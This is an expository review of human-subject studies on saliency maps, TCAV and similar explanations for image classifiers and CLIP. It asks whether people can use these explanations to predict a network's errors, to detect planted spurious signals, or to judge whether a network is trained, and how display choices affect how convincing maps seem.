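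Kim and colleagues propose a different kind of explanation, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user collects example images of a concept, such as stripes, along with random images. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal activations for the two sets, and the vector $v_C$ at right angles to its boundary represents the concept. The method then checks whether moving an image's activations in that direction would raise the class score, and reports the share of the class's images for which it would:

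$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ of the class with } \nabla h(x) \cdot v_C > 0}{\text{number of images of the class}},$$

where $h$ is the class score as a function of the activations. If stripes would raise the score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the result is 0.8. Random images also yield a vector, so the researchers repeat the calculation, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose results don't differ reliably from 0.5.

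The TCAV results closely matched the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions. The comparison with saliency maps is uneven, though, because the researchers compared the TCAV numbers directly with the truth, while 50 people judged the maps. A single number for "caption" is hard to misread, but TCAV produces it only if someone thinks to test for captions.

### Predicting when a network will fail

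If people learn from maps what a network relies on, they should be able to predict its answers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 64 people with a technical background. The network was a VGG-16 that could report several objects in one photograph. For each of 14 new photographs, participants predicted whether the network would report a cat (in half of the task) or a horse (in the other half). They received a fixed payment plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

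With each new photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images and how the network had classified them. The network had found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation for these examples, but never for the new photograph, so they had to apply what they had learned from the examples. Half the participants, assigned independently of who saw maps, also saw the network's class scores.

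Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the model's answers correctly, against 55.1 per cent for those who did not (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one answer in 14. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain, calculated from the reported spread and group sizes, runs from almost zero to about 11 percentage points. Showing class scores made no significant difference.

The published figures also let us work out where the gain came from. Alqaraawi and colleagues report accuracy by type of outcome for all 64 participants. Their conclusion gives slightly different figures for the network's errors, which fit the 32 participants with maps exactly. Subtracting these participants from the total gives the following breakdown:

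| What the network did | Number of photographs | Correct without maps | Correct with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 6 | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 29.7% | 43.8% |
| Reported an absent animal | 4 | 44.5% | 49.2% |

Almost all the improvement came on photographs the network got wrong, especially those where it missed an animal. For photographs that contained the animal, the sensitivity measure $d'$ rose from about 0.28 without maps to 0.67 with them. This is encouraging because errors are what a developer most needs to foresee. But only four photographs showed a missed animal, so one or two unusual pictures could account for the result, and the researchers warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about each type of outcome separately. Even with maps, participants predicted the errors less accurately than a coin toss would. They expected the network to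 be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, when it was right in 42.9 per cent.

Confidence did not differ between the groups. The groups differed most in how they described the network. When asked which features it was sensitive to, participants with maps mostly named things that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. These features made up 83.9 per cent of their answers, against 54.6 per cent for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours of a horse photograph.

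This shows that people noticed what the maps highlighted. It doesn't show that their descriptions were right, because the researchers did not remove ears or legs to see whether the network's answer changed. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast or lighting, which can affect the answer but aren't located in any one part of the image. A map also doesn't show how far the score would fall without the ears, or whether the legs would make up for them.

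*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) asked 150 online workers to guess which wrong label a classifier had given each image, with the correct label shown. Saliency maps lowered their accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. In the bus-and-train experiment by Im and colleagues, even artificial maps designed to reveal the answer did not help significantly. Together with the small gain for cats and horses, these results suggest that people rarely work out from highlighted pixels a rule they can apply successfully to new images.

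### Searching for an unknown signal

The people in these experiments knew what to predict, but an engineer checking a network before a hospital uses it may not know what to look for. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied whether explanations can reveal a spurious signal in that situation. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use.

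The researchers explicitly warned a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals. The others, the "blinded" group, got no warning. Participants saw the network's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, with TCAV results, or with the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings out of 5, and an asterisk marks results the researchers reported as statistically significant.

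| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, without a warning, participants did not conclusively reject the spurious network with any of the explanations. This is true, since participants with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results or influential training images gave it a 3, the middle of the scale. But the explanations had some effect, because the control group, who saw only predictions, gave both networks a 4. Participants with influential training images also gave the other network a 3, so these images did not help them tell the networks apart.

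A warning did not make the SmoothGrad maps more useful, since participants who saw them gave the same median ratings with and without it. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV results rejected the spurious network. The warning alone did not help either. When warned, the control group rated the spurious network above the normal one. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and can hide or exaggerate small shifts.

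The question also concerned whether the network was sound, not what it relied on. A participant could have seen that the network used the planted signal and still recommended it, perhaps because its predictions were correct. The earlier dog-breed study planted backgrounds instead, and there SmoothGrad maps lowered the average rating by much more. Some maps did help people predict the decisions of Colin and colleagues' biased husky and wolf classifier, perhaps because participants could first study a series of them.

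#### False alarms

The 2022 study also compared the maps themselves, using SSIM. For the networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, with the hospital tag as the planted signal, the average values were as follows:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
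| Normal network on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Normal and spurious network, both on tagged X-rays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal and spurious network, both on X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The second and third rows measure false alarms. A normal network hardly ever changes its answer when the tag appears, but its maps resembled the ideal map of the tag almost as closely as the spurious network's maps did. For gradient maps of dog photographs, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal than the spurious network's, at 0.76 against 0.71. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods highlight the tag whether or not the network relies on it.

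These scores measure similarity rather than human judgement, and they may overstate the problem. An ideal map of a small tag is almost entirely black, and shared black areas raise SSIM, so a mostly dark map can score well even if the tag isn't bright. The researchers' example maps are better evidence on this point because a viewer can see where the bright pixels are.

The last row represents an engineer who sees no tagged X-rays. A high value in this row means that the spurious network's maps look normal. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.75, so its maps would raise little suspicion. The other methods scored below 0.4, so their maps differed between the networks. But two normal networks that start training from different random weights also produce different maps, so an engineer who sees an unfamiliar pattern cannot tell whether a defect or the starting weights caused it.

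Some signals never show up as a bright patch on the map. When the planted signal was a blurred background, the gradient maps of the spurious network had an SSIM of only 0.21 with the ideal map, even on blurred X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which affects the whole image and not a region that a viewer could circle. For visible signals, they advise looking at images that contain the suspected signal and computing the map for the class that the signal predicts.

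### What a program can find in the maps

People may miss a spurious signal because the maps contain no trace of it, or because they can't recognise the trace. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities by replacing the viewer with a classifier. They trained it to classify maps by whether they came from a normal network or from one that relied on a planted signal.

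For each signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different starting weights. They trained the program on the maps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on new images and the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy in this test is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50 per cent means that the program learned nothing useful from the maps. Because it was tested on networks it wasn't trained on, it couldn't succeed by memorising the quirks of individual networks.

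The approach comes from information theory. If normal and spurious networks are equally common, a person who hasn't seen the map is missing one bit of information about which kind it came from. With a perfect classifier, the remaining uncertainty would be

$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{normal}}, P_{\text{spurious}}),$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures in bits how different the two collections of maps are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were seldom good enough for this estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues used plain accuracy instead.

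They tested Integrated Gradients on dSprites and 3dshapes, two sets of computer-generated images of shapes. The planted signal was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table gives the program's accuracy for all images, and for those that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class the signal predicted.

| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
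|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, the program recognised a spurious network almost every time, even from the map of an image that did not contain the signal. Cardozo and colleagues see no obvious sign in these maps that a person could use, but this is their own impression, since they did not test any people. However, an engineer who expects a bright stripe would find none in the map of an image without a stripe.

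This result is consistent with the impossibility theorems, even though they apply to Integrated Gradients, which is both complete and linear. The theorems concern all the models that could exist in a rich class, while the program only had to deal with networks from one training procedure. Among those networks, certain patterns in the map may correlate with reliance, and a program can learn them from examples. On another dataset, the same patterns might be unrelated to reliance.

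The program also had an advantage that an engineer rarely has. It learned from 140 networks with known labels, and the spurious ones all relied on the signal it later had to detect. The signal was therefore unknown only in that the image didn't have to contain it. The program may also have detected a side effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the signal. The shapes are far simpler than photographs or X-rays, and accuracy varied a good deal even between the two collections.

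Cardozo and colleagues also object to the SSIM measures. They made artificial maps of pure noise, which the program could not tell apart (its accuracy was 51.2 per cent). Yet the SSIM values for these maps were between 0.965 and 0.996, about as high as for ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found values near zero for pairs of noise images. Scaling may explain the conflict, because SSIM approaches 1 when the maps' scores are small compared with the constants in its formula. A threshold for "weak" or "high" similarity in one study may therefore not hold in another.

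To get the information that the program found, a person would have to see the pattern and know what it means. Experience in reading maps may help little without a collection of networks whose defects are already known. Where such a collection exists, software could check the maps instead.

### Guessing the prompt behind a heatmap

A similar question arises with newer vision-language models such as CLIP, which measure how well an image matches a text prompt. A saliency map for such a model shows which parts of the image contribute to the match. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) studies maps that highlight one object when the prompt names another, such as a dog when the prompt is "sheep".

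CLIP represents each prompt as a vector of length 1, and the vectors of different concepts overlap. Over all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the average cosine similarity was 0.59. Let $a_{\text{dog}}$ and $a_{\text{sheep}}$ be two such vectors with a cosine of 0.6. We can then write

$$a_{\text{sheep}} = 0.6\, a_{\text{dog}} + r,$$

where $r$ is the part of "sheep" at right angles to "dog". If the map depends linearly on the prompt's vector, the map for "sheep" is 0.6 times the map for "dog" plus a map for $r$. In a photograph of a dog without any sheep, the second part may contribute little. Normalisation then stretches the rest to full brightness, and the viewer sees much the same picture for both prompts. Linearity is only an approximation for several of the methods, but all five that the researchers tested highlighted absent objects more strongly when the prompts were more alike,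 with correlations between 0.18 and 0.35.

Their remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes the overlap before computing the map. In the example, it would keep only $r$, rescaled to length 1. In practice, the method subtracts what the prompt shares with a list of related concepts.

To test whether the correction helps people, Bilgiç and colleagues recruited 200 participants from 21 countries. They used 50 photographs, each showing at least two different objects. For each photograph, they made maps for two objects that were present and one that was absent, using five methods with and without the correction. Each participant inspected 31 maps, including one attention check, without knowing the prompts. For each map, they chose which of the two visible objects the model was focusing on, or "none of them", and rated their confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated how well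 the map had helped them understand it.

The correction significantly improved accuracy, confidence and trust, and the improvement held across levels of education and experience with AI. According to the reported test statistics, the choice of method accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in accuracy as the correction did. People therefore respond to what such maps contain, and a better calculation can make the maps easier to read.

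However, the corrected maps in this study were made with a list of related concepts that contained only the two visible objects and the absent one, so the method was given exactly the objects to subtract from the prompt "sheep". A user with an unfamiliar photograph would first have to work out what it contains.

Participants also had to recover the prompt, which is different from finding out what the model relies on. A map for "horse" that covers the horse lets them answer correctly even if the match depends mostly on the saddle. In a separate test of faithfulness, Bilgiç and colleagues blurred or restored pixels in the order of their scores and recorded how the model's prediction changed. They summarised the result as a gap, which is larger for more faithful maps. With the correction, the gap grew from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM but stayed at 6.6 for LeGrad, a method designed for vision transformers.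 A correction can therefore make the prompt easier to name without making the map more faithful to the model.

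## What makes a saliency map convincing?

Someone looking at a photograph of a junco knows that it shows a bird before they see any map. If the map then highlights the bird, it matches what they would have pointed to, and they naturally conclude that the network recognises birds for good reasons. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a network that had learned nothing would produce the same map, which the viewer can't see.

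Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let $T$ mean that the network is trained, $R$ that it is random, and $m$ that the map outlines the bird. Then

$$P(T \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(m \mid T)\,P(T) + P(m \mid R)\,P(R)}.$$

Suppose the viewer starts out undecided, so $P(T)$ and $P(R)$ are both 0.5, and a trained network produces a map that outlines the bird 95 per cent of the time. A viewer who assumes that a random network does so only 5 per cent of the time will be 95 per cent sure that the network is trained. But some methods copy the photograph's edges with almost any weights. If a random network produces such a map 85 per cent of the time, the correct probability is $0.95/(0.95 + 0.85)$, or about 53 per cent, so the viewer should be nearly as undecided as before.

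Looking at more birds adds almost no evidence, because a method that copies the edges of one photograph will copy those of the next. The mistaken viewer still multiplies the odds by 19 for each match and reaches 361 to 1 after two. A map is more useful if a random network would rarely produce it. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, only the network trained to identify the espresso left the baboon dark. If trained networks do this 80 per cent of the time and random ones 10 per cent, an undecided viewer who sees one such map should be 89 per cent sure that the network is trained.

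Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support one's existing beliefs. The mistaken viewer shows one form of it by checking that the map fits their hypothesis but not how well it fits the alternative. They might also take a vague patch beside the bird for the bird itself, or dismiss a bright patch of sky as noise.

### The map the viewer would have drawn

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned the comparison between a map and the viewer's expectation into a formula. According to their theory, viewers first assume that the network would label an image as they would. They then compare the map $e$ with the map $d_c$ that they would have drawn to justify each possible label $c$, and lean towards the label whose drawing it resembles more. Their belief that the network chose $c$ for the image $x$ is

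$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}, \qquad p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e,\, d_c))},$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is their belief before they see the map and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity. (The $e$ with an exponent is the usual constant, not the map.) The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly a mismatch counts. The exponential comes from a law by the psychologist Roger Shepard, which holds that people's readiness to treat two things alike falls off roughly exponentially as the things become less similar.

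With two labels, only the difference between the two similarities matters. One photograph in the study came with the labels "toaster" and "quill". Suppose a viewer initially gives "quill" a probability of 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 4. The map has a similarity of 0.8 to their quill drawing and 0.3 to their toaster drawing. The odds for "quill" start at $0.3/0.7$ and grow by a factor of $e^{4 \times 0.5} \approx 7.4$, which raises the probability to 0.76. If the map resembled both drawings equally, the factor would be 1 and the probability would stay at 0.3.

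Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs. A ResNet-50 had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants chose which of two labels, the true one or a wrong one, the network had given. One group of 41 saw only the photographs, and another of 46 also saw saliency maps. A further 137 people marked the regions that mattered for one of the two labels, and the researchers used the averages of these drawings in place of $d_c$.

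When shown no maps, participants expected the network to give the true label in 73 per cent of trials, although it had done so for only 34 per cent of the photographs. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people project their own judgement onto the network. But participants who assumed that image classifiers are usually right would have answered in much the same way.

Maps improved participants' predictions of the network's answer by 14 percentage points on photographs that the network got wrong, and worsened them by about 3 points on those it got right. An odd-looking map led many participants to expect a mistake, so they weren't just confirming what they believed. But the same habit misleads people when a network reaches the right label in an unfamiliar way. On 33 of the 89 photographs, participants with a map predicted the network's answer less accurately than those without one.

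The theory's predictions for each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' success. Some of this agreement comes from using the first group's answers as the starting belief. A version that used only those answers had a mean squared error 0.014 higher (95 per cent interval 0.004 to 0.024). We estimate from the reported spread of the changes that this version's total error was about 0.035, so adding the comparison with drawings removed roughly 40 per cent of it.

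The drawings differed somewhat from the maps that the theory describes. For the true label, the researchers just told people to enclose the named object, while for the wrong label they asked what the "robot" had attended to. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true label, because their drawings strayed too far from the average.

More importantly for randomised networks, the study used one trained network and one method of making maps, and no participant saw an uninformative map. The formula doesn't cover that case either, because it sums only over labels and leaves out the possibility that the map has nothing to do with the network. If the theory holds, a map that copies the whole photograph would often resemble both drawings about equally, so viewers would keep their initial belief that the network probably got the label right.

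### Human-drawn masks

Drawings can also be used to measure plausibility. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) collected them for 1,100 photographs. Ten online workers circled the areas of each photograph that best represented the object, and the more workers circled a pixel, the higher its value in the combined mask. For animals, the workers tended to choose the face, so the face has a higher value than the tail, whereas an ordinary object outline would give both the same value.

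The researchers then trimmed each mask to the object's exact outline. This corrects drawing errors, but it means the background can never count as important. If a network relies on the snow behind a dog, a faithful map loses points for showing it. Mohseni and colleagues state that their masks do not measure how faithful a map is to the network.

The masks predict only moderately well which maps people like. When 200 other workers rated Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10, the ratings correlated at 0.43 with the maps' agreement with the masks and at 0.27 with their agreement with plain outlines. Agreement with the masks therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in the ratings. Nobody rated any map below 3, although several fit both kinds of mask poorly. In most of these cases, the photograph showed several animals and the map marked only one.

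Raters objected more when a map missed part of the animal than when it extended into the background. LIME, which hides patches of the image and records how the output changes, produces blocky maps. Raters scored these lower than Grad-CAM's smooth maps, and agreement with the masks did not explain the difference.

### Can people recognise the scene from the highlighted part?

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues in Dresden tested plausibility by measuring people's performance on a task instead of asking for their opinions. Participants read a word such as "lighthouse", then saw a photograph with only the highest-scoring 5 per cent visible. They decided as quickly as they could whether the visible part matched the word.

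Two kinds of segment came from people and two from a ResNet-152. The human segments came from an earlier study by the group, *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023). Its 25 participants classified the photographs while a device tracked their gaze, and also outlined the area they thought most relevant. The computed segments came from Grad-CAM and XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores within connected regions of the image.

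In the first experiment, participants could often rule out a word without recognising the segment, because a patch of office looks nothing like a desert. The second experiment therefore used only similar alternatives, such as a windmill for a lighthouse. The researchers analysed data from 24 participants in each experiment. Later, 32 people who had taken part in one of the experiments rated how well each segment depicted its class. The table shows the error rate in the second experiment and the average rating out of 10.

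| Segment chosen by | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 4.0% / 9.4 | 6.2% / 7.0 | 12.9% / 7.2 |
| Human drawing | 4.2% / 9.7 | 9.0% / 6.8 | 10.4% / 7.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% / 6.7 | 6.0% / 7.2 | 15.0% / 7.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5% / 8.6 | 16.2% / 4.5 | 19.4% / 5.7 |

Grad-CAM was worst for objects, where it often showed the base of a lighthouse and hid the top. XRAI was worst indoors, where it picked out chair seats and dark screens that could belong to many rooms. The ratings followed the error rates closely, so people could tell which segments were recognisable.

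These results also show why overlap with a human map is an incomplete measure of plausibility. In the earlier study, human and computed maps overlapped least for landscapes, yet participants did not do significantly worse with Grad-CAM's landscape segments than with the human ones. Different parts of a landscape such as a desert are about equally informative. People may also mark the wrong parts of an image. Müller and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people needed fewer pieces to recognise a scene when the pieces came in the order of a network's scores than when other people chose the order. The human order put the main object first and left out the surroundings.

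Recognising a lighthouse from a segment is a different task from judging the network. In the earlier study, the Grad-CAM maps always explained the correct class, even when the network had predicted another. If it had classified a lighthouse as an oil rig, the map still showed what supported "lighthouse". A viewer could find such a map entirely convincing and have no sign that the network's answer was wrong. When Müller and colleagues had the network classify the segments, the computed ones that were easy for people were largely easy for the network too, but this was not true of the human ones.

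### Do people do better with the maps they rate highly?

Ratings and performance agreed in Dresden, where both concerned the same visible patch. They can disagree when the task is to judge the network. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to one of three kinds of map for a ResNet-50. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the network labels correctly. They also predicted which of six other photographs it would label correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust.

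People neither preferred Guided Backpropagation nor did best with it, though the researchers had expected both, because they thought human perception favours edges.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
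| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best result on mathematical metrics, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

None of the ratings differed significantly between the methods, although the intervals include differences in trust of about a third of a point. The Grad-CAM group estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than both other groups, and made significantly better predictions about single photographs than the LIME group. These differences were small, and because the study had no group without maps, we can't tell whether any of the methods helped. After the instructions and practice, 96 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how to use maps to evaluate a classifier, but participants misjudged more than a third of the photographs.

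Guided Backpropagation did best on most of the metrics, even though its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers. Deletion and insertion both aim to measure faithfulness, but they rank Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM in opposite orders. Deletion blackens pixels from the highest score down and tracks the probability of the class, so lower is better. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.07 and Grad-CAM 0.13. Insertion adds pixels back to a blurred copy, so higher is better. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.85 and Grad-CAM 0.90.

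Kares and colleagues also checked whether participants made better estimates for classes where the maps scored well on a metric. In several cases, better metric scores went with worse estimates. The metric that came closest to being a useful stand-in for participants' performance was the share of the map's total score inside a box around the object. A higher share went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. But each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. Some classes may be easier to judge regardless of what the maps look like.

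#### Trusting a map from a less accurate network

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from three networks: an ordinary one, one trained adversarially (on images altered to cause mistakes), and one trained adversarially that also slightly blurred its internal feature maps. The table shows the ratings alongside each network's accuracy and a faithfulness score, which measures how fast performance fell as pixels were removed, starting with the highest-scoring ones. In cells with two numbers, the first is for Fashion-MNIST and the second is for CIFAR-10.

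| Training | Accuracy | Faithfulness score | Sufficient information (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% / 90.9% | 0.22 / 0.20 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 79.9% / 80.5% | 0.21 / 0.23 | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% / 80.8% | 0.23 / 0.24 | 3.33 | 3.14 |

The students trusted the ordinary network's classifications least, although it was the most accurate of the three. The other two withstand deliberately altered images far better, but the students saw no accuracy figures. They described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and said the third network's matched the object better. In a side-by-side comparison, 58 per cent found the third network's map the easiest to understand, and 15 per cent chose the ordinary network's.

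These ratings measure how convincing people find the maps, not how faithful the maps are, because the students had no way to check what the networks computed. Trust rose by a full point, while the faithfulness scores differed by at most 0.04. All the maps were also exact gradients of their own networks, so a speckled map can be accurate if the network's gradient is speckled. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports significant differences between all pairs of networks, with p-values below $10^{-10}$, which is hard to reconcile with the gap of 0.06 in trust between the last two.

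### Heatmaps, contours and masks

The same scores can look more or less convincing depending on the display. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, compared three displays with 90 participants, 30 for each. A binary mask shows only the pixels above a threshold. A contour display draws lines through points of equal score, like the height lines on a hiking map. A heatmap gives every score its own colour.

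The maps came from Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, and the researchers chose ones whose fit to the object was debatable. Some overshot, covering the object and much of the background. Others undershot, covering only a small part of the object, and the rest partially overlapped it. Each participant judged 60 maps, 20 of each type. They saw each map in nine versions with different thresholds or colour ranges, and selected all the versions they thought faithfully captured the outlined object.

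Participants selected more versions when the map overlapped more with the object. Overlap here is the area the two share divided by their combined area. An extra 0.1 of overlap added about 0.85 selections with contours, 0.80 with heatmaps and 0.44 with binary masks. People evidently used the gradations in contours and heatmaps to discount weakly highlighted areas, which a binary mask shows at full strength. Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly, though participants found contours more tiring.

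Overshooting maps got 3.59 selections on average, and undershooting maps got 2.41. Mohseni and colleagues' raters were also more forgiving of extra background than of missing parts. This tolerance might help a random network's map seem convincing, since a copy of the whole photograph includes the object as well as the background. But both studies used Grad-CAM maps from trained networks, so it is unclear whether people would be as forgiving of a fine-lined copy.

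The best threshold depended on the type of map. For overshooting maps, participants preferred higher thresholds, which shrink the highlighted area towards the object. Suppose Grad-CAM gives a dog a score of 0.9 and the grass around it 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 shows both, while 0.6 shows only the dog. The second picture would probably convince more people, but it hides the grass, which may be what a developer needs to know about. Zhao and colleagues built a tool that predicts how viewers will respond to each setting. A designer could use it to make a map clearer, or just to make it look better aligned.

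### What scale, sign and overlay can hide

Normalising each map separately hides differences in magnitude. Suppose Integrated Gradients gives three pixels the scores $(0.45, 0.30, 0.15)$ in one network and $(0.015, 0.010, 0.005)$ in another. The scores add up to a change of 0.90 in the first network's output and 0.03 in the second's. Dividing each set by its own maximum turns both into $(1, 0.67, 0.33)$, so the pictures are identical. If we divide both by 0.45 instead, the second becomes $(0.033, 0.022, 0.011)$, which looks almost black on a screen.

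A shared scale has drawbacks too. It can make a weak map look black even if its pattern is meaningful. A brighter map also need not come from a better network, because multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten changes the size of its gradients but not the class it chooses.

Dropping the signs also hides whether a pixel supports or opposes the class. For example, two networks might give four pixels the scores $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1, -0.1)$ and $(0.5, -0.4, 0.1, -0.1)$. These add up to 0.9 and 0.1 because the second pixel's score has the opposite sign. A one-colour display shows $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)$ for both networks. A two-colour display keeps the difference, but red and blue dots in a fine speckle can blend into purple.

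Laying a transparent map over a photograph can show an object that isn't in the map. Suppose the photograph has a bird with a brightness of 0.9 on a background of 0.1, and the map is a uniform 0.5. Mixing them equally gives 0.7 for the bird and 0.3 for the background, so the bird is clearly visible even though the map doesn't distinguish it from the background. Mohseni and colleagues showed their raters overlays, while Zhao and colleagues put the photograph and the map side by side, but neither team compared the two arrangements.

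Zhao and colleagues tested the type of display and the threshold on people, but only asked them to judge whether a map fits an object. Their Grad-CAM maps had no negative scores, and they did not compare separate scales with shared ones. Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative scores separately, and Padmanabhan and colleagues printed the original values, but neither group tested its displays on viewers.
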